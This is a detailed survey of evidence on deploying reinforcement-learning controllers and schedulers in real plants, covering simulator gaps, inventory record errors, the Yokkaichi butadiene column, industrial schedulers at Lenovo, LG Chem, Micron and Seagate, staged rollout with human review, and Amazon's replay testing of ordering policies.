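Late data are a particular problem for dispatching. Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching*, simulated one machine whose waiting jobs could be blocked by a hold in the factory's software, a physical fault or a human override. They used two hand-written rules, "earliest due date" and "shortest processing time", to keep the effects of learning out of the comparison. Each decision took 0.85 time units from reading the data to committing the job. One version always committed the chosen job, while the other cancelled the choice if news of a block arrived before the commitment. The table gives the average tardiness, weighted by each job's priority.

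| Delay in the data (time units) | No second check | Second check before commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | 13.69 | 13.07 |

Faster data alone made little difference, because the first version ignored data that arrived after it had made its choice. The check was almost useless with the longest delays, because the data usually arrived too late. With medium delays, it reduced failed dispatches from 62 to 49 per run without changing throughput. No check of the available data could have caught the remaining 49. The simulation used invented disturbance rates and only one machine, so the size of these effects could be quite different in a real factory.

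Hoss and Klarmann also propose a way to find out why a dispatch failed. For every decision, their software records the job the policy chose, the response of the factory's production system, what physically happened, and any human override. If the data already contained the reason for the failure, the policy made an avoidable mistake; otherwise, the fault lies in the data. A factory that doesn't separate these cases may retrain a sound policy when the actual problem is a reporting delay.

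### Two errors in stock records

The filter for the 100-tonne hazardous store is provably safe only if its records are correct. Suppose they show 60 tonnes on hand and 30 in transit, but the site holds another eight tonnes because nobody booked in a delivery. The filter allows an order of 10 tonnes:

recorded total = 60 + 30 + 10 = 100

true total = 68 + 30 + 10 = 108

If the plant uses nothing before the deliveries arrive, the store will hold 108 tonnes while every screen shows 100. A better ordering policy wouldn't help, since the filter would allow the same order. A physical count or an eight-tonne error margin would prevent the breach.

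A shop can have the opposite problem. Suppose the system records 12 units on a shelf that is really empty, perhaps because of theft, and reorders when the record falls to five. Customers can't buy the product, so the record stays at 12 and the system doesn't reorder, leaving the shelf empty until a person notices. Retail researchers call this inventory freezing. A learned controller may also wrongly treat the lack of sales as a lack of demand and lower its stock target.

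Errors in inventory records are common. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) compared records with physical counts in 11 British supermarkets. Of about 140,000 records, 35.3% were correct, 39.4% were too high and 25.3% were too low. The wrong records were off by about six units on average, in shops that held an average of 13 units of each product. An earlier study by DeHoratius and Raman found errors in 65% of records at 37 American shops. Warehouse records have errors too, but probably of a different kind, since no customers handle the goods.

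Rekik and colleagues also used a matched pair of small city-centre shops to measure the effect of a full stock count. The count raised sales by about 11% over the first two months, and the whole gain came from products whose recorded stock had been too high. This figure may not be typical, because the study covered only two shops. DeHoratius and Raman had estimated by simulation that frozen stock costs about 1% of sales, which they regarded as a lower bound.

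The belief update can help a shop decide which shelves to check. Suppose a product normally sells two units a day at random, and 2% of such shelves are empty even though the inventory record shows stock. One day without a sale raises the probability of an empty shelf from 2% to 13%. A second day raises it to 53% and a third to 89%. Rekik and colleagues describe a similar approach in a field experiment by Chuang and others in 2016, where runs of days without sales triggered checks on eight products. The checks increased sales of those products.

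Another option is to subtract the expected losses from the record a little at a time, but *Big Data–Supply Chain Management Framework for Forecasting* (2023) points out that nobody knows the exact loss. Counting can also introduce errors. A 1960 study cited by Rekik and colleagues traced about 80% of discrepancies to the procedures for correcting them.

### Causes that better data would not remove

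A controller with perfect information about the plant can still fail if the simulator it trained in wrongly predicted what the plant would do next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes several such errors. Researchers from the University of Granada and the heating supplier Georg Fischer trained a controller in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a house in the Madrid area, and then ran it in the real house while people lived there. Every 30 minutes, the controller set the temperature of the heating water and opened or closed the valves of the underfloor circuits.

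The digital twin did not accurately reproduce how sunlight through a large glass front warmed some rooms above the comfort range even with the valves closed. Its simulated valves also moved instantly, whereas the real ones took one or two minutes, but this error hardly mattered because decisions were half an hour apart. Lost Wi-Fi connections mattered more, because a valve that missed a command could stay in the wrong position until the next decision.

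A simulator may also allow actions that the plant does not. Mulayim and colleagues note that simulation studies often let the controller choose the heat output directly. In their house, the controller could change only the thermostat setting because they had no access to the manufacturer's control logic. Similarly, a factory simulator might let a schedule move a lot straight from one machine to another when the real lot has to wait for a cart.

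Training can increase the effect of simulator errors by favouring policies that benefit from them. Suppose a typing mistake gives one colour change on a coating line a set-up time of 10 minutes instead of 60. The policy will learn to use that change too often. Small errors have a similar effect when developers choose between many policies. If 20 policies would perform equally well in the plant, and simulator errors shift each one's score at random with a standard deviation of 3%, the highest score will be about 5.6% too high on average. Testing the winning policy on new scenarios from the same simulator doesn't correct this.

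Even an accurate simulator goes out of date as machines wear and products change, a problem called drift. Manjavacas and colleagues tested controllers against drift by simulating a building whose materials conducted 10–20% more heat and whose windows and walls were leakier. The controllers kept the rooms comfortable but used more energy. The test covers gradual ageing, but not changes such as an extension to the building.

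The controller can also change the operation that produces its data. In the Madrid house, the floor responded slowly, so occupants who felt cold sometimes adjusted the thermostat several times before the first change took effect. These adjustments worked against the controller and made its effect hard to measure. Factory planners could interfere in the same way by moving urgent lots forward by hand. Kröger and colleagues say they have not yet studied how their coating-line controller would interact with human expertise.

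Ordering policies may affect the accuracy of stock records. Rekik and colleagues found more record errors for products that shops restocked more often and for products with higher average stock. A controller that orders smaller quantities more often increases restocking frequency but lowers average stock, so its net effect on errors is uncertain.

Engineers can separate some of these causes by experiment. They can measure how much hidden state degrades performance by giving the policy complete information in the simulator, then removing or delaying one input at a time and retraining after each change. Any drop in performance comes from the missing or delayed information, because the simulated plant is otherwise the same. They can check for wrong dynamics by feeding the plant's recorded actions into the simulator and comparing its predictions with the recorded measurements. Persistent errors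 in one direction suggest a wrong parameter. If the simulator is accurate on some days and inaccurate on others that look identical in the data, the cause is probably something unmeasured.

### One policy in a simulator and in real equipment

Few studies publish results for the same policy in both the simulator and the plant. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which proposes a low-cost physical test platform, finds that most reinforcement-learning studies of connected devices were done only in simulation. Much of the available field evidence comes from heating and cooling in buildings. Buildings are useful test cases because, like process plants, they respond slowly and have few sensors, but a dispatching policy faces different problems.

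*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) summarises work by Silvestri and others, who trained a controller to cool a building through its concrete structure. In simulation, it matched the temperature control of an idealised predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

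The policy clearly worked in the building, but these figures don't show how large the gap between simulation and reality was, because the simulated result compares the policy with a near-perfect controller and the building result compares it with a rule. To measure the gap, a study would have to report the same quantity in both places, such as the average deviation from the target temperature, under similar weather.

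Manjavacas and colleagues don't have such a figure either. Their controller kept the house within the comfort range with few exceptions, but they estimated its savings only in the simulator. They explain that a fair comparison is difficult in an occupied house because the floor still holds heat from the previous controller after a switch, and the weather and the occupants' habits change from week to week. The trial took place in late March and early April, so it provides no evidence about the coldest months.

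A field result can depend heavily on the comparison used. Mulayim and colleagues estimated that their learned controller saved 20.9% of heating energy relative to a constant thermostat setting, after adjusting for the weather (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.4%). But it kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, against 19.9 °C under the constant setting and an average preference of 19.5 °C, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Adjusting for the cooler rooms reduced the estimated saving to 8.0%. A conventional predictive controller saved 18.1% before this adjustment and 11.3% after it, and neither difference between the controllers was statistically significant.

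Mulayim and colleagues found four earlier field tests in homes, which together lasted only 43 days. One test's savings were calculated against a simulated baseline, so its result depended partly on a simulator.

For factories, the most relevant overview is a 2025 literature review by Stöckermann, Feudel and others on validating and deploying learned dispatching in chip manufacturing. According to Liu and colleagues, it identifies validation, transfer from simulator to factory, and monitoring as recurring concerns. Hoss and Klarmann cite it for the point that successful deployment also depends on safety, explainability, and how well the controller fits into operators' work. Yedidsion and colleagues, describing Applied Materials' commercial scheduler, likewise list reliability, ease of use for operators and connections to older software among the main obstacles, and a higher score in simulation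 doesn't help with any of these problems.

### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy for hidden state is to measure it. The second check in Hoss and Klarmann's simulation and the stock count in Rekik and colleagues' shops both had large effects without any change to a policy. If measurement is impossible or too expensive, a state estimator can combine a model with the available readings, and the belief update is the simplest example. For quantities such as temperature or composition, engineers often use a Kalman filter, which tracks a best estimate and its uncertainty instead of a probability for every possible state.

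Another approach is to give the policy a memory of past observations and let training find the useful patterns. In the cutting example, two rough batches in a row are much stronger evidence of wear than one. Manjavacas and colleagues tested a version of PPO with memory, but two newer learning methods balanced comfort and energy use better in the simulated house, and the team deployed one of those. In this house, at least, memory didn't make up for a less effective learning method. Memory also can't reveal a fact that hasn't yet affected the data, such as a quality hold that an inspector imposed a minute ago.

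Developers can address uncertainty about the dynamics by randomising the simulator. They vary its parameters between training runs, for example by letting furnace runs last anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 hours. The policy can't rely on exactly three hours, so it tends to leave some slack, which wastes capacity if real runs always take three. The range also has to include the real plant's values. Liu and colleagues find evidence that trained schedulers can cope with larger problems of the same kind and with some changes in processing times, but no evidence that one policy can transfer between different kinds of scheduling problem.

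Calibration adjusts the simulator to match plant data. In the Madrid house, outdoor humidity and sunshine differed considerably from the weather file used in training. Manjavacas and colleagues raised the average values in the simulator, changed how the values fluctuated, and retrained the controller. They report that it then performed better in the house, but they don't say by how much.

Indoor humidity in the twin still didn't match the house, because occupants showered and left the bathroom door open. The team added sudden releases of moisture to the twin and let them spread to neighbouring rooms. Humidity was one of the inputs that most influenced the controller's decisions, so a shower might well have affected the heating. Removing humidity from the inputs might have been simpler, as long as performance in the simulator didn't suffer. The team had already had to retrain the controller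 without two other inputs, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of water returning to the heat pump, because the house had no sensors for them.

Fine-tuning improves the policy using records from the real operation. Mulayim and colleagues' controller began by imitating the house's previous controller from historical data and then adjusted itself during use. It adapted within one or two days, but the first report of discomfort came on the second day. A separate rule prohibiting settings below 17 °C limited the possible harm. The study didn't test a version without fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the energy saving came from fine-tuning.

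Records of normal operation also contain little information about unusual actions. If a house has always been kept at one temperature, its records contain little data on how fast it cools. The model fitted by Mulayim and colleagues had a negative coefficient for sunshine, meaning that it treated sunshine as cooling the house, but its simple physical structure still prevented erratic control.

If a command to change a thermostat's setting fails but the system logs the new setting anyway, the controller wrongly learns that the setting had no effect. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the device before learning from the result. External software and measurement faults interrupted their controller five times, for about seven days in total.

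When none of these remedies covers a situation, the controller should at least detect that the situation is unfamiliar. *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated warehouse vehicle that steered by camera. A second network learned to compress and rebuild the warehouse images seen in training. It rebuilt images poorly when obstacles had new shapes and colours, so the size of the error served as a warning. The vehicle could then stop and wait for help. The preliminary results suggest that the warning can identify some situations that lead to collisions. It can't detect a fault that leaves the image unchanged, such as weak brakes.

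### Detailed or simple simulators

Developers disagree about how much detail a training simulator needs. The argument for detail is that a policy can't learn to handle something the simulator leaves out. The Madrid team's controller worked in a real house without further training, and the team narrowed the gap between the simulator and the house by adding details such as showers to the simulator. In dispatching, a rule that does well in a model with too few machines can do badly in a large factory, however carefully engineers calibrate the model.

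Mulayim and colleagues argue that building a detailed simulator for every house brings back the engineering effort that learning was supposed to save. Their method needed no such simulator, and they estimate that installing it in another house would take about two days of control work, compared with five for the conventional predictive controller. Either would also need four days for equipment. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed cooling system based on the same idea, learning continuously from the building's own data.

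Adding detail to a simulator can also make it less accurate. If a simulator has hundreds of adjustable parameters, many different sets of values may fit two weeks of plant data, and some of these will give poor predictions under a new policy. Plant data can determine a few parameters much more reliably. Silvestri and others used a simple model that treats the building like an electrical circuit, with resistances for insulation and capacitances for stored heat. They calibrated it on measured data, and their policy outperformed every rule they tested in the real building. Simple models also run faster, so developers can train for longer or try more variations. Alibaba also trains its ordering policy on a deliberately simple model of stock.

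None of these studies trained the same kind of policy in both a simple and a detailed simulator and compared the two versions in one plant, so the dispute remains open. The better choice probably depends on whether the controller can correct its mistakes. A heating controller receives new temperatures every few minutes and can correct a moderate prediction error at the next step, which favours a simple, well-calibrated model. A dispatcher that has cleaned too many wafers can't undo the decision, so its simulator needs every important limit, such as the maximum wait, even if its processing times are only approximate.

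## Evidence from factories and process plants in operation

A controller in a real plant has to cope with late data, worn equipment and operators' habits, whether or not its developers simulated them. Field records are therefore the most direct evidence that a learned controller works, but they are scarce, and most come from the firms that built or bought the system. The best-documented case in process control is the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, which a learned controller has run for more than four years.

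### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. According to a joint statement by Yokogawa and JSR (Yokogawa, 2022), Yokogawa built and maintained the controller, while JSR supplied plant data, set the task and evaluated safety. As the plant's owner, JSR would also have suffered most from an accident.

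The controller first learned in a simulator how to set the column's two valves. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating data, checking whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Control Global reports that the team went back to training whenever an action was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. This review could expose strange actions, but it couldn't confirm that an action was good, because recorded data can't show how the column would have responded to different valve settings.

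For the next six months the controller worked in advisory mode. The team checked that the product stayed within specification and that veteran operators were satisfied with the proposals. The operators had been adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes. If the controller made proposals at the same rate, the operators reviewed about 17,500 of them. The published accounts don't include the number they rejected.

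Closed-loop operation began on 17 January 2022 and lasted 35 days, through rain and snow. ENEOS reports that nobody had to take over from the controller and that no product was out of specification. But in an interview published by Yokogawa, a member of the plant staff recalls that nervous operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

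The controller resumed operation after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. By March 2023, it had run for almost a year while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and ENEOS had formally adopted it. The companies' accounts differ on whether the controller had changed after the shutdown. In the joint statement on the adoption, Yokogawa (2023) says that the same control model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. According to the interview, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true, for example if the old model would have kept working but the team improved it anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence that a policy can keep working after changes to a plant without retraining.

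### The steam saving and the clean record

Both companies report that the controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 statement limits the comparison to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole plant. The companies don't explain in the statement how they allowed for differences in weather or production volume. Such adjustments can matter a great deal, as they did in the Indiana heating trial. A large saving is still plausible at Yokkaichi because, as the staff point out, the controller can operate both valves at the same time, which a person can't do.

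Under the 3 ÷ n rule, 35 days without a takeover are still compatible with a takeover on about 9% of days. ENEOS says the controller has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model, which puts the upper bound for such problems at about 0.2% of days, or one every 16 months. This calculation treats days as independent and relies on the company's own count. The bound is good for a controller whose usual mistakes waste steam or spoil product, but it would be far too high for releases of butadiene, which is flammable.

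No independent party seems to have measured these results. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* repeats the 2023 announcement, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The strongest evidence is probably that ENEOS kept the controller. Operators could return to manual control at any time, so the company had little reason, apart from publicity, to keep a system that caused trouble.

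### What protects the column

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The controller can act only within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms, interlocks (which block an operation unless certain conditions hold), emergency shutdown and fire protection systems all remain active. Operators can switch the controller off, and the team planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

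Because the limits, alarms and interlocks also prevent accidents, the lack of accidents is only weak evidence that the model itself is safe. If an interlock had corrected the controller once a month, the plant would still have had no accidents. The number of times these barriers had to act would be much better evidence, but the companies haven't published it.

Staff describe the fallback as a return to normal operation of the control system. For these two valves, that meant manual adjustment, because conventional automation had not managed to control them. The fallback therefore depends on operators who can still adjust the valves by hand. ENEOS said it adopted the controller partly because experienced staff were retiring, and after four years some operators may have had little practice. Regular manual shifts would maintain their skill but use some extra steam.

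### Five scheduling systems in routine use

Dispatching and planning systems are also in routine use. At two sites, staff review each schedule. *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned model that assigns orders to 43 assembly lines at LCFC, Lenovo's largest laptop factory. A mask prevents the model from choosing assignments that break the encoded limits. Planners can change part of the schedule and lock it, and the software then reschedules the rest.

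The other site is LG Chem's plant at Daesan in South Korea, which heats naphtha until it breaks down into ethylene, propylene and other raw materials for plastics. In *Naphtha Cracking Center Scheduling Optimization using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Yoon and colleagues (2024) report that staff get schedules from a web service and use them to run the plant. According to Liu and colleagues, the staff inspect several candidate schedules and choose one.

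*Practical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Photolithography Scheduler in Mass Production* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned scheduler in a display factory for photolithography, the step that prints circuit patterns with light. It runs in parallel with the factory's older rule-based scheduler, and software sends the machines whichever schedule scores better on fixed performance indicators. The software will usually reject a poor learned schedule, but it would still choose one that scores better and breaks a limit missing from both the indicators and the filters on the learned scheduler's actions.

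The chipmaker Micron gives its learned software the narrower task of adjusting a hand-written scheduling rule. The rule scores each waiting job on several weighted factors, and the job with the highest score goes next. In *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sood, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) use learned agents to set each machine's weights, which engineers had set by hand.

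The fifth system has no learned policy, but it is a useful comparison. *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants* (Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler at Seagate's factory in Northern Ireland, which makes recording heads for hard disks. A simulation-based search adjusts the priority of wafers across the factory, and optimisers then schedule each group of machines.

| Site | Reported use | Baseline | Who released or reviewed decisions | Alternative to a poor proposal |
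|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display factory | One year, with four months of published comparisons | Rule-based scheduler | Software, using fixed indicators | The rule-based schedule |
| Lenovo | Since 2019 | Manual planning | Planners | Manual changes |
| LG Chem | In use by 2024 and still in 2025 | Simulated comparison | Plant staff | Another candidate schedule |
| Micron | Duration not stated | Engineers' default weights | Engineers each shift, later software | The default weights |
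| Seagate | Trial from March to May 2022, continuous from June | Three dispatching methods, compared by calculation | Software, in areas chosen by managers | Weaker guidance or fewer machines |

Liu and colleagues found no documented recovery after a failure in any of these cases. The last column therefore lists the recovery options that were available, without evidence that any of them worked in a real failure.

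### How strong the reported gains are

The display factory, where the system made about 480 decisions a day, has the best comparison of the five because both schedulers worked there over the same period. Kim and colleagues report that the learned scheduler came closer to its production targets and needed less set-up time. But the learned schedule ran only when its indicators looked better, so the times when it ran may not be typical. Assigning days to the two schedulers at random would give a fairer test, although the factory would have to run some schedules it expected to be worse.

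In Lenovo's before-and-after comparison, scheduling time fell from six hours to 30 minutes, the backlog of orders fell by 20% and order fulfilment improved by 23%. The time saving almost certainly comes from the software. The other gains are harder to attribute, because demand, staffing and suppliers also change from year to year. Liang and colleagues credit the work with $2.69 billion of extra revenue in 2020, a year when people working from home bought far more laptops than usual. *Reinforcement Learning Greatly Improves Production Efficiency in Large Manufacturing Plants*, from INFORMS, the professional society that published the Lenovo paper, puts the total since 2019 at over $4.6 billion. Both figures also measure revenue rather than profit, so they don't show how much the scheduler was worth.

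The team at LG Chem had thought even a 0.1% improvement would be significant. Hong, in *Won LG Awards 2025 Customer Satisfaction Award*, reports a gain of over 3%, worth more than 10 billion won a year, but doesn't define the baseline. Liu and colleagues note that the profit comparisons in the 2024 paper came from a simulator.

Sood and colleagues chart the percentage gain in output at Micron's bottleneck machines for each shift. A zero can mean either no improvement or a negative effect with a return to the engineers' settings. The paper doesn't make clear whether those settings were restored before the shift, which would make zero correct, or the agents' weights stayed in force and the chart shows a loss as zero. In the second case, a 4% gain in one shift and a 3% loss in the next would appear as an average gain of 2% instead of 0.5%. The chart therefore can't support the paper's conclusion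 that there were "virtually no downsides".

The improvement Seagate measured depended on the baseline. Over 14 days of factory data, the new system reduced priority-weighted production times by 9.8% compared with "first in, first out", but by only 1.15% compared with the best set of hand-written rules. Two medium-priority classes took longer than under those rules. The team calculated these gains from separate 12-hour snapshots, so the figures exclude any benefit that builds up over longer periods.

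Konstantelos and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is difficult to measure in the factory itself, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. They were already comparing real production with a simulation of the old rules that used the actual machine availability, but the paper gives no results from this comparison. They also counted the temporary rules that specialists switched on or off by hand to control the flow of wafers, which is one of the few published figures on manual intervention in a deployed scheduler. The count fell to under 150 a week. The paper reports this as a decrease of over 300%, which is impossible, but presumably means that the earlier count was at least three times as high.

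Reports from 2025 and 2026 add little performance data. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that a learned process controller reduced control error by 60% and cut the time under manual control from 20 days to less than one. It doesn't name the plant or say how long the controller ran. Yedidsion and colleagues describe fail-safes and automatic retraining in their commercial scheduler but report no results from a factory.

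A follow-up from LG, *Enhancing Naphtha Cracking Center Scheduling via Population-Based Multi-Scenario Planning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2025), is more useful because it describes weaknesses. It reports that a single poor action by the learned agents can invalidate a whole multi-week plan, and that the right reward is often hard to specify. The researchers therefore add a planning algorithm to complement the agents.

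### From advice to closed-loop operation

Yokkaichi, Micron and Seagate all introduced their systems in stages. Micron's agents first ran in shadow mode, where they suggested changes and predicted the results. Engineers then decided shift by shift whether to follow the suggestions, and eventually the agents ran by themselves. Seagate's managers could choose which groups of machines the new scheduler guided and how strongly, so they could start with small changes whose benefit was easy to check.

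| Stage | Effect of the controller's output | What the firm can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | None | Whether proposals look sensible on live data | How the plant would respond |
| Advisory mode | Takes effect if a person accepts it | How the plant responds to accepted actions | What happens without human corrections |
| Limited closed loop | Takes effect within set bounds or on a few machines | How the controller copes with its own mistakes | Effects on the rest of the plant |
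| Full closed loop | Takes effect wherever the controller applies | Long-term performance and some rare faults | What the old method would have achieved |

Success in advisory mode doesn't guarantee success in closed-loop operation, because in advisory mode people keep correcting the process. Suppose a controller's settings raise the level in a column by 1% too much every 15 minutes. In advisory mode, an operator rejects or adjusts each setting, and the records show only a series of small disagreements. Without the operator, the level would reach the edge of the ±5% band used at Yokkaichi in 75 minutes. Before switching to closed-loop operation, engineers should check whether the rejected settings all err in the same direction.

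A limited closed loop exposes this kind of error while restricting the damage. Engineers can cap how far each valve moves, or let a dispatcher control only one group of machines. A small dispatching trial may be unrepresentative, though. In the Infineon simulations, controlling only the furnaces achieved little. A local trial can also move a queue to a part of the factory that nobody is measuring. Seagate's team found it most valuable to start with machines that feed many areas, since these offered the most opportunities to avoid bottlenecks, but the gains there may not carry over to other machines.

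Full closed-loop operation saves the most labour and responds fastest, but it is hardest to justify where mistakes are severe or irreversible. Liu and colleagues propose that automatic release is more valuable when errors are less serious and the fallback is better able to meet the deadline. No study in their review tests this directly, but it fits the cases fairly well. Micron could undo a bad choice of weights at the next shift, while Yokkaichi, where an error could disturb a chemical process, spent six months in advisory mode and kept separate protection afterwards.

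Firms rarely publish what a controller must achieve before it moves to the next stage. Sood and colleagues mention acceptance criteria set in advance but don't list them. Such criteria might include a maximum rate of serious rejections, a successful test of the fallback, and a minimum trial period that covers the main operating conditions. Six months of advice could miss a season, as could the 35-day run in January and February. Yokkaichi's later year of operation was the first test in summer heat with the controller running the process.

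### Whether people can catch mistakes in time

Advisory mode protects against bad proposals only if the reviewer can recognise them before they take effect. The time available for this differs between the sites. LG's plans cover several weeks, so staff can spend hours on one. Lenovo's planners gained time to review because the software produces a schedule in half an hour. The display factory makes a decision every three minutes on average, and Seagate's software produces new schedules for thousands of lots every few minutes. A person can check only samples of such output.

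Reviewers with enough time can still miss a mistake that is hard to see. In the furnace example, a reviewer who approved each of the three batches separately would miss the breach, just like the mask that ignored the other batches. LG's staff face a larger version of this task, since one poor action can ruin a plan that otherwise looks sensible. A program that checks the complete plan against every encoded limit will find such mistakes better than a person. People are more useful when they know facts that the software lacks, such as an unrecorded fault or a customer's change of mind.

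Reviewers also reject good proposals. Suppose 1% of 480 daily proposals are bad, and a reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. On an average day the reviewer correctly rejects about four proposals, wrongly rejects about 24 and lets one bad proposal through, so only about one rejection in seven is right. After a few weeks, the reviewer may well conclude that the software is nearly always right and stop looking closely. A low rejection rate can therefore mean either that the controller has improved or that reviewers are no longer checking its proposals carefully.

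The operators who phoned at Yokkaichi had noticed unusual valve movements, but the movements seem to have been sound. The controller is useful partly because it does things people wouldn't think of, so surprise alone is a poor sign of error. The calls also suggest that some operators felt they needed permission to stop the controller. A few minutes on the phone hardly matter when a level drifts slowly, but they could matter a lot in a faster process, so operators should know in advance that they can stop the controller without asking.

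A plant could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by inserting known bad proposals during advisory mode, with a separate block to keep those proposals from reaching the equipment. If the reviewers caught all of 30 such proposals in time, the plant could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of similar errors. That miss rate might be acceptable for errors that only delay orders, but it is too high for a limit that protects people. The plant needs automatic protection for such a limit, however good the reviewers are.

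Published records don't show how often human review works in practice. Liu and colleagues found no complete account of overrides for any of the four learned schedulers, and the accounts of Yokkaichi don't give a rejection rate.

### What the audit can and cannot count

Liu and colleagues searched for published scheduling systems that use learning. The search covered work available by 26 August 2026 and produced 2,408 candidates. They assembled a library of 148 works and classified 101 studies in detail. Their register lists the four learned systems described above as in routine use, with Seagate as a conventional reference case.

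The register also contains five bounded trials, only one of them in a factory. On a production line for water heaters, a learned scheduler sent commands to real equipment for about 13 minutes and handled 23 requests. The other four trials tested the scheduling of computing work on clusters of servers. They used real hardware, but did not involve materials that can spoil while waiting, as semiconductor wafers can.

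Dividing the four systems by the 101 studies would not give the share of learned schedulers that reach routine use, partly because the four are not among the 101. More importantly, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose works for their library to cover different designs and difficult cases, and added 90 of the 148 by hand. A sample chosen this way can show that a kind of system exists, but not how common it is. A more thorough search for factory deployments would probably have found more, even with no change in the industry.

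Of the five systems in routine use, the structured search found only the one in the display factory. The other four were added separately. Academic searches therefore probably miss other deployments, especially at firms that publish nothing. The register also records what the sources report, without independent checks of the firms' claims.

### Missing failures

The field records show that learned controllers can do routine industrial work for long periods under stated controls. They don't show how likely the next project is to succeed, because a firm that abandons a learned scheduler after three months has little reason to write a paper about it. If 20 firms had tried and 16 had given up, the published record could look much as it does now.

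The evidence also lacks near misses, such as an hour when the controller pushed a level towards its limit and an operator stepped in, or a shift when a dispatcher nearly let a batch spoil. Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they reveal weaknesses sooner. To make them useful, a firm would have to record what the controller proposed, which protection acted, and how much time was left. It should keep operational events, such as late lots, separate from demands on safety equipment, because hundreds of operational events could otherwise hide a few safety demands.

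There is equally little evidence on fallbacks. Operators at Yokkaichi can return to manual control, but the published accounts don't cover how long a handover takes or how well the column runs afterwards. A plant can measure both with planned handovers at different times of day, including some when the process is already disturbed, since a handover on a quiet afternoon is a much easier test than one during a cold night with a changing feed.

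Retraining a controller makes its old record less relevant. Micron's system automatically triggers retraining, evaluates the new agents and rolls out updates to its factories, but Sood and colleagues don't compare the results before and after an update. In the interview, the staff at Yokkaichi say they are building a new model and can return to the current one if the new one fails. The current model's clean record won't apply to its replacement. The interlocks, the rule-based limits and the operators' experience will carry over if the new model has the same task.

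## Evidence from replenishment: replayed history and live trials

Developers can test an ordering policy that has never run by replaying months of real demand, because customers usually decide what to buy without knowing how much the retailer has ordered. The records of the Yokkaichi column could not be replayed this way, because they could not show how the column would have responded to different valve settings. Ordering policies have also gone through live trials, including one in which Amazon randomly assigned products to the old and new policies.

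### Why past demand can test a new policy

Suppose a shop recorded demand of 80, 120, 60 and 100 units over four weeks. It tops up its stock every Monday, and the goods arrive immediately. The table shows those weeks replayed with two stock levels.

| Week | Demand | Top up to 100: unsold | Top up to 100: lost sales | Top up to 130: unsold | Top up to 130: lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
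| 2 | 120 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 60 | 20 | 160 | 0 |

The higher level saves 20 sales, but the shop has to store 100 more units for a week. This comparison is valid whatever the shop really ordered, provided that the demand figures are complete and demand is exogenous, meaning that the shop's orders do not influence it. Factory records rarely allow such a replay, because choosing a different lot would have changed every later queue.

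### Amazon's proof and its randomised trial

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, gave a formal version of this argument. They treat demand, delivery times, prices and purchase costs as exogenous. Prices qualify mainly because Amazon matches its competitors' prices. The only thing left to simulate is the stock, which follows from simple arithmetic:

new stock = max(old stock + deliveries − demand, 0)

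They then prove how accurately a replay measures the reward of every policy on a list. With N products and K policies, the following holds for all K policies at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

error per product and week ≤ range × √(ln(2K/δ) ÷ 2N)

For 80,000 products, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.81% of the difference between the highest and lowest weekly reward that any product can earn. Testing a million policies raises this limit to only 1.05%, so developers can compare many policies on the same history. In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, by contrast, a record may be useful only if the old policy made the same decisions as the new one. With one yes-or-no decision a week for 19 weeks, there are 524,288 possible sequences of decisions.

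The guarantee can still be weak. If the best-selling product can earn $100,000 in a week and the average product earns $100, an error of 0.81% of the range is about $800, or eight times the average. The proof also assumes that products are independent, but a cold spring or a recession affects thousands of them at once. Amazon's test covered 19 weeks ending in August 2019, so it did not include Christmas.

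Madeka and colleagues trained their policy on the preceding 104 weeks. The stock equation is simple enough that the training program can calculate how a small change in each network weight would have changed the total reward, and adjust the weights accordingly. In the replay, a policy with perfect knowledge of the future scored 100, the learned policy scored 79.3, and the best conventional rule in the test scored 74.3. The newsvendor rule, a textbook calculation that balances the cost of ordering one unit too many against one too few, scored 65.5. The learned policy therefore earned about 21% more than the newsvendor rule, but only about 7% more than the best conventional rule.

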